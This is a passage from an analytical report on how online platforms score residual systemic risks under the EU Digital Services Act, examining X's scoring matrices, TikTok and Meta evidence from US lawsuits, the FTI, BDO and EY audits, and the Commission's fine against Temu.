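Defenders of risk matrices do not usually claim that the matrices measure harm. Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, says they promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and bring some consistency to setting priorities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to see which issues are most significant. In a later reply to critics, Talbot objects that Cox's paper used poor examples of scales, and points out that Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

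X's scores allow a fair test of this defence. A risk that scores at least as high as another on both likelihood and severity, and higher on at least one, ranks higher under any sensible method, whether or not the method multiplies the scores. The fifteen assessments form 105 pairs. In 59 of them, one risk outranks the other in this way. In 15, the two risks have identical scores. In the remaining 31, one risk scores higher on likelihood and the other on severity, so their order depends on how the scores are combined.

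The matrix is a reasonably good rough guide to inherent risk, provided that the underlying scores are right. Terrorist content and child sexual abuse material rank highest whatever numbers X assigns to its grades, but the comparison between hate speech and gender-based violence is among the 31 doubtful pairs.

The defence is less convincing for residual ratings, because most of the Medium risks have tied scores, which offer little help in choosing between them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. This doesn't prove that matrices fail, since Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) that most of the theoretical criticism concerns quantitative matrices and that few people have studied qualitative ones.

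Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants, using invented flood risks. Matrices did not always help people understand the risks better than a short text. When each grade stood for a fivefold increase, labelling the grades 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 improved understanding. X could similarly have printed events per year beside its likelihood scores.

According to a leaflet on this research from the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, members of the public got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right with a common type of matrix. People also preferred to move risks across a colour boundary, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A company with the same bias might work first on a risk just above a boundary, such as terrorist content at 15, even if it could prevent more harm elsewhere.

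Companies have good reason to use different scales because their services differ. A marketplace that sells dangerous toys and a search engine that ranks health advice cause different kinds of harm, and a single set of definitions might fit neither. This does not justify vague grades, because each company could still define its own grades.

The best argument for X's scale is that X published it, so readers can test how much each choice matters. They cannot do this for TikTok or Google, whose judgements may be just as arbitrary. But X disclosed its formula much more fully than its reasons for the scores it entered, and Cox wanted users of matrices to explain such embedded judgements.

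## Could a residual risk rating be shown to be wrong?

A residual risk rating usually can't be shown to be wrong, at least from what the platforms publish. Most companies don't say what findings would have led them to rate a risk higher or lower, so almost any later discovery is compatible with the rating they gave. Readers can sometimes show that a company broke its own scoring rules, and X's 2025 report contains a likely case. Evidence from US lawsuits and from Romania's 2024 presidential election casts doubt on particular safeguards, but it can't refute ratings that aren't tied to a specific level of harm. Companies could give testable ratings for harms that can be counted, and the lawsuits suggest that they already collect much of the data.

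### What "medium" rules out

A claim is testable if some possible observation would count against it. "Fewer than 5 in every 10,000 views go to scam videos" is testable because a count could find 8. A "medium" rating for the residual risk from scams is testable only if the company also says what "high" would look like. Otherwise, if a researcher finds 8 in 10,000, the company can reply that this is what it meant by "medium".

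Some ratings could be shown to be wrong from the ordinary meaning of the words, since nobody would accept "low" for a service on which every second video promoted fraud. This is harder for ratings in the middle of the scale, where most of them fall. X's 2023 likelihood scale was better than most in this respect because its ratings predicted when the next incident would occur. Outsiders could have checked those predictions if X had defined an incident.

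TikTok's 2025 rating for fundamental rights is harder to test. ECNL reviewed three rounds of reports from five platforms and found that TikTok named the five rights it considered most relevant but gave all fundamental rights together one residual rating, "Medium". TikTok did not describe how severe or likely the effect on each right was. If freedom of expression got much worse while privacy got somewhat better, nobody outside the company could say whether the rating should change.

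ECNL cites figures that bear on a residual risk rating. In the first half of 2025, TikTok received over 3 million complaints about its moderation and restored around 1.3 million pieces of content, or 43%. YouTube reversed 247,357 of 483,750 decisions, just over half. TikTok also reports that its automated moderation is more than 98% accurate, and ECNL criticises the company for not discussing how that figure fits with so many successful appeals.

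The two figures can both be right. People mostly appeal when they think the platform made a mistake, so the success rate of appeals doesn't reliably indicate the error rate of all decisions. If TikTok made 65 million decisions in those six months, it could have made 1.3 million mistakes and still been 98% accurate. But 1.3 million wrongful removals could be considered a serious interference with free expression or acceptable for the sake of safety, and a "Medium" rating is compatible with either judgment.

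Some of the evidence platforms offer would look good whether or not their measures worked. TikTok publishes how much content it removed proactively and treats this as a sign that its moderation works, though removals also rise when users upload more illegal videos. As ECNL notes, the count means little without an estimate of the total amount of illegal content and how much of it TikTok missed. X's "restricted reach" labels limit how many people see a post. Users appealed only about 2% of these labels, and X inferred that about 99% were accurate. This inference treats every label that nobody appealed as correct.

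Liberties and EPD reached a similar conclusion about elections and civic discourse. In the reports published in late 2025, they found no baselines, no measured outcomes and no comparison with what would have happened under different measures. On a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", they rated Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X "weak" on whether outsiders can assess their mitigation, and Meta "very weak". They published the questions behind these grades but no rule for turning answers into grades, so readers would find it hard to check whether Meta deserved the lower grade. One of the questions is whether a platform explains year-to-year changes with data or only with refinements to its method.

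### How X's ratings moved with its method

In its 2024 report, X found that residual risk had fallen in five areas since 2023, even though political and societal risks had increased. The five were hate speech, child sexual abuse material, freedom of expression, elections, and a group of other fundamental rights. X credited better controls, but also "a more refined evaluation of the risks".

The refinement changed what the scores measured. X now estimated probability from the number of enforcement actions it had taken, such as suspensions and removals, and relied heavily on user reports to estimate how many people a harm reached. It also merged its fifteen assessments into thirteen and recalibrated the inherent risks to fit the new data. X disclosed these changes and warned that the recalibration did not mean one risk had grown relative to another.

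Using the same kind of data for every risk makes the scores more comparable. But an enforcement count can fall even when the risk hasn't. If X dismissed half its moderators, it would probably take fewer actions, and the estimated probability of harm would fall. User reports can also mislead because people report some violations more readily than others, as X partly acknowledged. Many of the people who see child sexual abuse material went looking for it and won't report it. Yet X lowered its score for the reach of this material from the maximum to "moderate" because relatively few user reports were about it.

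X mostly described its 2024 grades in words. Applying the 2023 scales to those words gives the labels X published for subjects such as terrorist content, hate speech and public health, so a reader can separate the effect of the recalibration from the effect of the new control grades. The table separates these effects for four of the five areas.

| Risk | 2023 result | 2024 result | If only the control grade had changed | If only inherent risk had changed |
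|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 12.5 Medium | 8 Low | 10 Medium | 10 Medium |
| Hate speech | 12 Medium | 10 Medium | 8 Low | 15 High |
| Freedom of expression | 12 Medium | 6 Low | 8 Low | 9 Low |
| Elections | 16 High | 12 Medium | 12 Medium | 16 High |

The residual risk for child sexual abuse material became Low only because X changed both scores. X wrote that no incident or outside circumstance had altered this risk during the year. It also gave a probability range of "likely" to "almost certain", but its High inherent risk rating matches only "likely". A probability of "almost certain" would have made the inherent risk Critical and the residual risk Medium.

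The recalibration did not always help X. For hate speech, it raised the inherent risk from High to Critical, and the residual rating would have been Low without the recalibration.

For elections, the improvement came entirely from regrading the controls from "ad hoc" to "defined". X had launched a policy against voter intimidation and suppression, documented its election procedures and started reviewing its work after each election. These are real changes to procedures, but they don't show whether results improved.

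X ties its priority tiers to its residual ratings and prints its scales and matrices in an annex, so ECNL's objection that X does not disclose thresholds or criteria for the tiers is a little harsh. The bigger obstacle to checking the ratings is that X blacked out many of the enforcement and user report figures. Readers can see that X suspended accounts for terrorist content and rated the probability "likely", but they can't see how many accounts it suspended or tell what number would have made the rating "almost certain".

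In 2025, X said it was following the 2024 method. It reported only one improvement, in elections, and credited it, in nearly the same words as the year before, to a more refined evaluation and better controls. The details do not support this. X graded its election controls "defined" in both years. It wrote that inherent risk had not changed in the wider area of elections and public security, but it lowered the inherent risk for elections from High to Medium because there were slightly fewer elections that year and they were much less risky. It then described the residual risk as improved while rating it "medium", the same as in 2024.

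Under X's matrix, a Medium inherent risk with "defined" controls should give a Low residual risk, and X gave public health that rating in the same report. Most likely, the election score did fall from 12 to 9, and somebody left the word "medium" in from the previous year's text. Readers can detect this inconsistency because X published its rules, but they still can't tell whether "low" or "medium" better describes the risk to elections on X.

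### Evidence from US lawsuits

Another way to test a rating is to compare it with the company's internal measurements. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU reports with internal documents and expert reports from lawsuits in which US states, school districts and families accuse the companies of harming minors.

TikTok's EU reports present screen-time tools as a safeguard against excessive use. According to internal figures for January 2024 to January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which TikTok switches on by default. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks, and at most 1.8% used sleep reminders. Another internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that encourage them to take a break.

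The plaintiffs also cite messages in which TikTok's management said it could accept a 5% drop in the time minors and excessive users spent in the app. Product teams then tracked the tools to make sure they did not reduce use by more than this. The 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds who used TikTok most spent more than four hours a day on it, so a 5% drop for them would be about 12 minutes. In an experiment, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

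Meta's EU reports list parental supervision as a safeguard. In March 2025, 0.38% of young US Instagram users were enrolled in it. Meta also offered a reminder to take a break, which its EU reports do not mention. Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use the reminder, and 0.4% switched it on.

These figures are good evidence against giving optional tools much credit for reducing risk. A tool that 1.5% of users switch on does little for the rest, however well it works. But adoption rates don't measure the remaining harm, and other safeguards reach far more people. TikTok, for example, stops sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. A company could accept every figure in the documents and keep its residual rating, because it never said how much late-night or compulsive use would be consistent with that rating.

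Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge limits to the comparison. Most of the data concerns US users, some of it is undated or older than the current safety features, and most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case. The companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

The documents show that both companies can make testable claims. TikTok set its 5% limit in advance and ran experiments to check it, although the limit protected time spent in the app. It also classified use of more than six hours a day as "objective harmful usage". The plaintiffs cite a Meta document that allowed changes to Meta's ranking algorithm to worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population.

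TikTok's 2025 report stated that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords. Chapman and Steinberg point out that nobody can tell from this number whether the filter works. TikTok's residual risk rating could have been shown to be wrong if the company had instead reported the share of EU minors who use the app for more than six hours a day, and the share at which it would act.

### The 2024 Romanian election

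In late November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist, pro-Russian candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Local civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying content that favoured him, and a declassified intelligence brief alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The constitutional court annulled the result, and the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok.

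EFF compared these events with TikTok's first published risk assessment. TikTok devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, but it defined the risk as the spread of election misinformation. It did not mention coordinated networks of fake accounts or manipulation of its recommendation algorithm, two of the main subjects of the Commission's investigation. Whatever level of risk TikTok chose, its rating did not cover these problems, so it could say that the rating was correct for misinformation and that the problem in Romania was a different one.

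Pointing out the missing category is more convincing than disputing a score would have been, because anyone can check whether the category is in the text. EFF also found no figures on how TikTok's warning labels affected users or how well the company enforced its ban on political advertising, which EFF calls notoriously easy to circumvent.

Romania is weaker as a test of a forecast. The assessment dated from 2023, more than a year before the vote, and the annulment does not establish how much TikTok contributed to the result. It is also hard to judge how strongly one case counts against a rating of "unlikely" unless the rating is defined as a probability. Suppose that TikTok had rated serious manipulation "unlikely" and defined this as a 5% chance in each national election. X counted 11 national elections in EU countries in the year to June 2025. If the elections are independent, at least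 one serious case would occur in 43% of such years, so one case would be weak evidence against the rating. If "unlikely" meant 0.5%, at least one case would occur in only about 5% of years, and Romania would be strong evidence against the rating.

### What would make a rating testable

For common harms, the company can state how much of the harm it expects users to see and then measure the actual amount by sampling content. The sample has to come from what users viewed, because a sample of what moderators caught leaves out everything they missed. The estimate needs an error range, and the company has to fix the boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high" before it sees the result.

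Sampling doesn't work for rare events, since years may pass without one. A company could instead give probabilities to specific scenarios, such as a network of fake accounts getting more than 5 million views in the month before a national election. After enough elections, outsiders could score the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does, so a company that repeatedly gives low probabilities to events that then happen will have a poor average.

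Outsiders can also test a safeguard directly, as the Commission did with test purchases on a marketplace. X cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which submitted advertisements containing false voting information and incitement to violence. X, which did not allow political advertising in the EU, stopped all of them. This result is evidence for X's safeguards because X could have failed the test, but it covers only advertising, and X cited the same study again in its 2025 report.

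When a company cannot measure a risk, it can at least record its reasons in a form that others can retrace. In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) propose a decision tree for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Assessors take one part of a platform, such as its recommendation system, and identify who it could affect and in what situation. They record which right is at stake, how the platform interferes with it and whether the interference is justified. They then assess features of the interference, such as its severity, duration and reversibility. The method also requires an explicit threshold for each category of risk and, where relevant, for users in vulnerable positions. The researchers developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts.

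A record like this can show where two people disagree about a rating, though it can't prove the rating is right. One assessor might think TikTok's "Medium" is too low because moderators wrongly remove more posts than the company assumed. Another might accept the company's figures but consider each wrongful removal more serious than the company does. Better data could settle the first disagreement but not the second. Auditors could also use the record to check whether they reach the same score.

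### An example with numbers

The invented video service from the start of this report rated its residual risk from fake medicines "medium". To make this testable, it could publish the following before the year begins:

- The measure is the share of EU video views that go to videos promoting counterfeit medicines, under a written definition that stays the same all year.
- Fewer than 1 in 10,000 views is low, 1 to 5 is medium and more than 5 is high.
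- The company expects the result to be medium.
- If the whole error range lies above 5 in 10,000, the company will introduce new measures within three months.
- No more than 5% of the videos it removes under this policy will be mistakes.

At the end of the year, an independent body draws a random sample of video views, and trained reviewers check the videos. The table shows three possible results with 95% error ranges.

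| Views sampled | Views of fake medicine videos | Estimate per 10,000 | Error range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 6.5 | Could be medium or high |
| 200,000 | 60 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.9 | Medium is supported |
| 200,000 | 130 | 6.5 | 5.4 to 7.7 | Medium is wrong |

The smaller sample can't show whether the rating is correct, even though its estimate is in the middle of the medium band. A sample of 200,000 views can show this clearly.

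The error ranges cover only chance differences in which videos were sampled. Reviewers also make mistakes, and even a few matter a lot when the rates are this low. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 in every 10,000 harmless videos, they will produce about 20 false cases in a sample of 200,000, a third of the 60 in the table. A second reviewer should therefore check every flagged video, and some unflagged ones to estimate how many the first reviewer missed.

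Without a limit on mistaken removals, the service could reach a "low" rating by deleting every video that mentions medicine. Suppose reviewers recheck 1,000 removed videos and find that 80 (8%, with an error range of about 6% to 10%) broke no rule. The service then fails this test even if few fake medicines remain.

The numbers 1 and 5 reflect how bad fake medicines are, and none of this justifies them. A service might tolerate 5 in 10,000 views for ordinary spam, but hardly for child sexual abuse material. A company could set the "high" boundary at 50 and be almost certain to pass, which is a reason not to let each company choose its own boundaries. EFF suggests that companies and regulators develop joint benchmarks with experts from civil society.

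### Objections to testable ratings

When a company's duty to act depends on a number, the company has a reason to improve the number instead of the service. It could narrow the definition of a fake medicine, move the videos from public feeds into private groups that the sample doesn't cover, or clean up just before reviewers arrive. Fixed definitions and unannounced sampling dates make this harder but can't prevent it entirely. Still, an undefined label is easier to manipulate, because the company only has to choose a different word.

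Platforms have good reason to keep some information secret. A seller of fake pills who knows which words trigger the filter will avoid them. But knowing that 3 in 10,000 views go to videos selling fake pills does not help the seller, so the risk of evasion justifies withholding far less than platforms do. Companies may worry more about giving regulators and litigants a precise figure. According to ECNL, giving researchers access to the data only partly substitutes for publication. Few civil society organisations have the expertise to analyse the data, and platforms make access difficult or refuse it.

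The amount of reviewing depends on how detailed the estimates need to be. At 30 seconds per view, checking 200,000 views takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one reviewer's working year. Any service with 45 million users can afford that, and reviewers can check the same sample for many harms at once. Equally precise estimates for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 24 times as long and need reviewers who speak them. ECNL found that X has no moderators for 13 of the 24. Companies could reduce the work by using software to include more suspicious videos in the sample, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation.

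Some harms to fundamental rights leave no posts to sample, such as when a local politician stops posting after a wave of threats. Researchers can survey people about whether they have held back, but the answers will not show how serious the loss is. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish a violation of a right, which is a yes-or-no legal conclusion, from an interference, which can be more or less serious depending on the context and on how the people affected see it. Any threshold for an interference therefore involves judgement. If only countable harms have thresholds, companies may neglect the rest.

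A company can still state what evidence would change its rating. TikTok could rate the risk to freedom of expression separately from risks to other rights, and commit to raising that rating if independent reviewers found that more than, say, 5% of its removals of political videos were mistakes. People would still disagree about how much weight the right deserves, but they could check one of the facts the rating depends on.

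## What happened when auditors checked the scores?

The auditors mostly checked how the companies produced and documented their ratings, and rarely whether a particular rating was right. FTI, which audited X in 2024, came closest to testing the scores. It rejected X's method for deriving residual risk from inherent risk, and X refused to act on the finding until the European Commission finished its own investigation. EY found in 2025 that Google's risk assessments complied with the law, but it asked for better records so that auditors could redo the ratings. Where the Commission had opened proceedings, auditors often gave no conclusion on the risk assessment.

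### What an audit has to conclude

An auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty in the DSA. Under the Commission's audit rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, quotes this rule. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on a duty has to explain why.

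Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the EU rules describe as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed any omissions, misrepresentations or errors. FTI defined it more loosely, as a level of comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely ...".

This standard suits some duties much better than others. EY could check 30 cases to find out whether Google tells people how to challenge its decisions on reported content. Two of the 30 lacked the information, and Maps, Play and Shopping each got a negative conclusion. There is no agreed correct answer to check a risk rating against. BDO warns that risk assessment is "inherently judgmental", and that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different measurements. It also lists developing the benchmarks among X's responsibilities, so X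 helps to set the standard for its own audit.

The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all the first audits, and many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. The exceptions were FTI, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Article 37 bars firms that sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, but it allows some other business ties.

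### FTI's audit of X

X's *Independent Audit* covers August 2023 to August 2024. FTI read the full version of the 2023 risk assessment, interviewed staff and reached these conclusions:

- **Article 34(1), assessing systemic risks:** positive with comments. FTI called X's approach logical and objected only that X had finished late.
- **Article 34(2), considering how recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and other factors influence the risks:** negative.
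- **Article 34(3), keeping the supporting documents:** no conclusion, because X did not supply them.
- **Article 35(1), reducing the risks:** negative.

FTI called the assessment logical under Article 34(1) but objected under Article 34(2) that scores fell "without any material logic to support the reduction". The structure of the law may explain this apparent inconsistency. Article 34(1) requires a company to consider severity and probability when assessing its risks, which X had done. No provision covers whether a control score is justified, so FTI may have put its criticism under the closest one.

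FTI's example was the sale of illegal products and services. X had listed five risks and five controls, but FTI found that the controls did not relate directly to any specific risk. They consisted of contacts with outside bodies, including law enforcement, and reports of historical data. X did not indicate how much it expected the controls to reduce the risk, but then halved the score. It described the residual risk only as the risk that bad actors would adapt and continue, and stated no tolerance level for it.

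FTI wrote that X had graded these controls "defined", but the annex to X's 2023 report grades them "managed", which is one grade better. The scores match the annex, because "managed" controls lower the score from 20 to 10, while "defined" ones would have lowered it only to 15, or High. Unless the confidential version differed from the published one, FTI got the grade wrong. The higher grade makes FTI's objection stronger, since X had given these controls more credit than FTI realised.

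The mistake also suggests that FTI did not recalculate the score. The procedures it describes are reading documents, collecting written answers and interviewing staff. Its findings on Article 34 do not mention two discrepancies that it would probably have found by checking the scores against X's scales. X gave child sexual abuse material a control score of 2.5, which is not on its scale, and called an election risk "almost certain" but scored it as "likely". Among FTI's other slips, its summary states that X does not preserve its supporting documents, although the detailed finding is only that FTI could not verify whether X does.

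"Without any material logic" is slightly unfair to X, which published the formula that lowers the scores but did not explain the control grade that goes into it. The DSA also does not require a tolerance level, so omitting one is not a breach in itself. But FTI was right that X's assessment did not show why these controls deserved their grade, or whether a residual score of 10 was good enough.

### How X measured its controls

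FTI's conclusion on Article 35(1) affects every control grade, so it matters more for the scores than the example of illegal products. X told FTI that it measured the effectiveness of its controls by the volume of prohibited content that its systems had missed and users had reported. FTI found no other metric and concluded that X could not confirm that its measures were reducing risk as expected. FTI had raised the need for metrics in several discussions, but wrote that techniques for monitoring effectiveness "did not seem to be understood or regarded as relevant".

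User reports miss content that people see but don't report, and their number can rise because X has made reporting easier. X also tracked removal rates and false positives, which FTI mentions elsewhere, but these do not show how much harmful content X's policies prevented.

FTI could not interview the staff it needed to investigate X's controls, and the evidence it received was limited and partly redacted, so X may have had better measurements than it showed. FTI's finding that X had not demonstrated that its controls worked therefore does not establish that they failed.

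FTI also questioned what X counted as a control. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves some offending posts up but shows them to fewer people. X presented this as a safeguard. FTI argued that X should assess both the limit on reach, as a control, and the risk of leaving the posts up. Omitting that risk could affect the ratings, because a policy listed only as a control can lower a residual score but never raise it. FTI also wanted X to separate risks from controls for its recommendation algorithms, assess each algorithm for systemic risks, and measure the accuracy of any it relied on as safeguards.

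### "Managed" controls for minors

In 2023, X graded its controls for minors "managed" and rated the residual risk Low. Its auditor, FTI, gave it a negative conclusion on Article 28(1), which requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. X accepted the age users entered unless it had evidence to the contrary, and FTI concluded that there was a "high and inadequately controlled risk" of minors lying about their age and seeing inappropriate content. FTI confirmed that X had several controls in place, but most were not specific to minors.

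These two judgements do not directly contradict each other, because FTI was describing one way minors could come to harm, while X's rating covered bullying, excessive use and many other risks. Article 28(1) is also a separate duty from Article 34. FTI acknowledged that the whole industry struggles with age verification, and it called X's process for removing users below the minimum age robust and effective.

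Still, "managed", the second-best grade, seems too high for X's controls when a child can avoid many of them by entering a false date of birth. X's definition of "managed" allows this grade because it covers how well a company documents and runs its measures, so X could meet it with safeguards that apply only to children who give their real age.

The problem also affects the severity score, which depends partly on how many people a harm reaches. X told FTI that about 3% of its users were minors. FTI pointed out that X could not estimate this confidently without checking ages. If many minors claim to be adults, X has underestimated the number at risk, and its protections for minors do not cover those who claim to be adults.

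### X's reply

In its *Audit Implementation Report*, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on Articles 34(2) and 35(1), giving the same reason for both. X said the Commission was already investigating it under these provisions, and that it would wait for the decision because it might settle what the provisions mean and conflict with FTI's findings. X listed no alternative measures for either article.

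Waiting makes sense for some of the recommendations, because X could have spent months assessing each recommendation algorithm separately, only to learn that the Commission wanted something else. There is less reason to wait on FTI's advice about measuring controls, which was to define what each control is for, choose indicators, collect data and test whether the control works. That work would probably be useful whatever the Commission decided.

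X replied that its measures on minors were proportionate because minors made up a very small share of account holders. That argument relies on the estimate FTI had questioned. X had a better argument about the age-verification standard FTI suggested as a framework. The standard allows companies to collect extra personal data, including biometrics, but under Article 28(3) platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. X said it would consider further measures once the Commission had published guidance.

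FTI had asked for the missing supporting documents, meaning the evidence behind X's risk assessments. X answered that it stores all its risk assessments in a dedicated folder, but did not mention the supporting documents.

### Why some auditors gave no conclusion

Commission investigations also stopped auditors from reaching conclusions. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta in the first half of 2024, partly over Articles 34 and 35. As a result, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok reached no conclusion on most of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG, a DSA auditor that had helped to design Google's scoring method, compared the audit reports from that year and found that auditors had declined to give an opinion on multiple duties for every platform under investigation, and had given no overall opinion in two cases.

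When BDO audited X for August 2024 to June 2025, it gave no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). The proceedings indicated that X's measures might not comply, but BDO said it did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to identify all the relevant risks or design adequate tests.

A Commission investigation does not make an audit impossible, since FTI reached its conclusions on the same three provisions when the Commission had already been investigating X for months. An auditor needs to know what standard to apply, and a positive conclusion would look foolish if the Commission later found a breach. But if auditors abstain whenever the Commission has doubts, the risk assessments it doubts will get less independent checking than the others.

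BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten missing conclusions, and said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". X (2025) emphasised this in its reply, and said that the missing information was beyond its control and that it had controls and processes in place for every provision under investigation. However, the more favourable opinion would have left out the disputed duties, so it provides no evidence about X's risk scores.

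BDO also reached positive conclusions on two duties where FTI had not. One was the protection of minors. BDO noted that X had assessed the risks to minors in its 2023 risk assessment, the same document whose scoring FTI had criticised. BDO also checked that X removed users under 13 and kept unsuitable advertisements away from users under 18. X redacted parts of the description of BDO's tests, but none of the visible tests deals with children who give a false age, which was FTI's main concern.

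The other was keeping supporting documents. BDO asked X about this and learned that the company *would* keep them for at least three years. BDO then inspected a redacted item and "ascertained that the risk assessment was preserved at least three (3) years". X's first assessment was less than two years old when the audit period ended, so BDO could not have observed this and presumably checked a policy or a storage setting. Like X in its reply to FTI, BDO referred at this step to the assessment and not to its supporting documents.

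The change from negative to positive probably had more to do with the auditors' different tests than with new safeguards, since X had rejected FTI's recommendations on minors. X may still have improved between the two audits. BDO followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard that most DSA auditors used, while FTI cited standards for auditing information systems. KPMG found it unclear what standard FTI had used to reach reasonable assurance.

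### EY's request to redo Google's ratings

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives the results of EY's audit of Google's five services for the year to May 2025. EY examined 352 obligations across the services and found that Google complied with 331 (94%). Every service still received a negative overall opinion, because each had at least one negative conclusion. Google objects that this rule gives an inaccurate picture, and it has a point, since one of Shopping's negative conclusions was for failing to summarise a single policy.

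None of the negative conclusions concerned the risk assessments. EY concluded "positive with comments" on Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) for all five services.

| Duty | X, 2024 (FTI) | X, 2025 (BDO) | Google's five services, 2025 (EY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Positive with comments |
| Consider design, moderation and other factors, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion | Positive with comments |
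| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive | No recommendation |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion | Positive with comments |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Positive | No recommendation |
| Overall opinion | Negative | Negative | Negative for each service |

EY's main comment was that Google should better document the reasons for its scores and include enough information "to support reperformance of risk rating as part of audit testing". In *reperformance*, the auditor independently works out the score from the same evidence and rules, then compares the results. Since EY asked for this information, it probably could not fully redo at least some of the ratings. It still concluded that Google had complied "in all material respects", so that conclusion must have rested partly on other evidence.

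EY also found that some of the statements Google scored were ambiguous. One concerned the risk that "an application or service" works poorly in some languages or countries, or for some ages. On Google Play, that phrase could mean the store or the apps it offers, and the two could deserve very different ratings. EY asked Google to make clear that it meant the apps, and Google returned to its 2023 wording. EY also wanted Google to explain in more detail how factors such as content moderation had influenced each risk, and to record whether new features assessed between annual reports changed the inherent risk or Google's preparedness.

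Google accepted these recommendations and said that, for the 2025 assessment, it had refined its explanations so that its internal assessment model contained everything needed to redo a score. This should help the next auditor but not the public, because Google does not publish the model.

### Do audits test the scores or only the process?

Auditors have so far mainly tested the process behind the scores. Ordinary audit methods fit risk scores poorly, as EY's threshold for a significant failure shows. Google reproduces this threshold for each duty. It is met if a control worked properly for less than 95% of the period or if there was an error of more than 5%, and other serious problems can also count. The threshold works for notices that Google should have answered. On a service with 40 risk ratings, three wrong ones would exceed the 5% limit, but neither the DSA nor the audit rules define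 a wrong rating.

The 2025 audits as a whole fit this pattern. KPMG found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, especially the duties to handle complaints, prioritise reports from approved organisations and deal with misuse. Auditors can check many of these duties by looking at individual cases. The Commission's requests for information, by contrast, focused mainly on risk assessment and mitigation. Auditors may have found fewer breaches in those areas partly because they gave no opinion on platforms under investigation.

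Re-performance, in which an auditor gives a second team the evidence and rules behind a rating and has them rate the risk again, would be an improvement. If the second team arrives at "high" where the first chose "medium", either someone has made a mistake or the rules are too vague to determine the answer, and the company should find out which. The auditor could do this for a random sample of ratings and publish how often the teams agreed, without revealing confidential evidence.

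But two teams can agree on a wrong rating. Anyone who applies X's formula to illegal products will get a residual score of 10, and a second team might agree that the controls are "managed", but neither result would show whether fewer people were buying illegal goods through X. If X followed FTI's advice and recorded what each control was meant to achieve and what it did achieve, an auditor could compare the two and challenge the grade.

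## What have regulators done when they judged a risk assessment too weak?

The European Commission has fined two online marketplaces over weak risk assessments. It fined Temu €200 million for its assessment alone, and AliExpress €550 million for its assessments and for failing to reduce the risks. In both cases, the Commission compared the assessment with outside evidence, including its own tests, and concluded that the company had been too optimistic. It did not announce what rating either company should have given, and the EU has no general guidance on how to score a risk. The Commission's other cases about risk assessments, including one against Meta, had not led to a fine by July 2026.

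### Temu and the test purchases

BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, filed complaints about Temu in May 2024. The Commission opened formal proceedings that October, published preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed the fine on 28 May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) makes three objections to Temu's 2024 assessment:

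- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and product tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU are likely to encounter illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendation systems, and the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal products further.

The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu to find out what shoppers encounter. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys were unsafe because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities showed that products in these categories often broke EU rules.

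The objection about frequency comes closest to rejecting a score, because a likelihood score for illegal products should reflect how often shoppers come across them. But the press release doesn't include the score Temu gave or the score it should have given. The other two objections concern Temu's evidence and the scope of its analysis, and would apply even if Temu had chosen the right rating.

The published evidence does not show what share of all products on Temu are illegal. The Commission gave no percentages and did not explain how the testers selected the products. It makes sense to test chargers and baby toys because they can injure people, but these products may break the rules more often than socks or notebooks do. Customs officers may also focus on parcels they already suspect.

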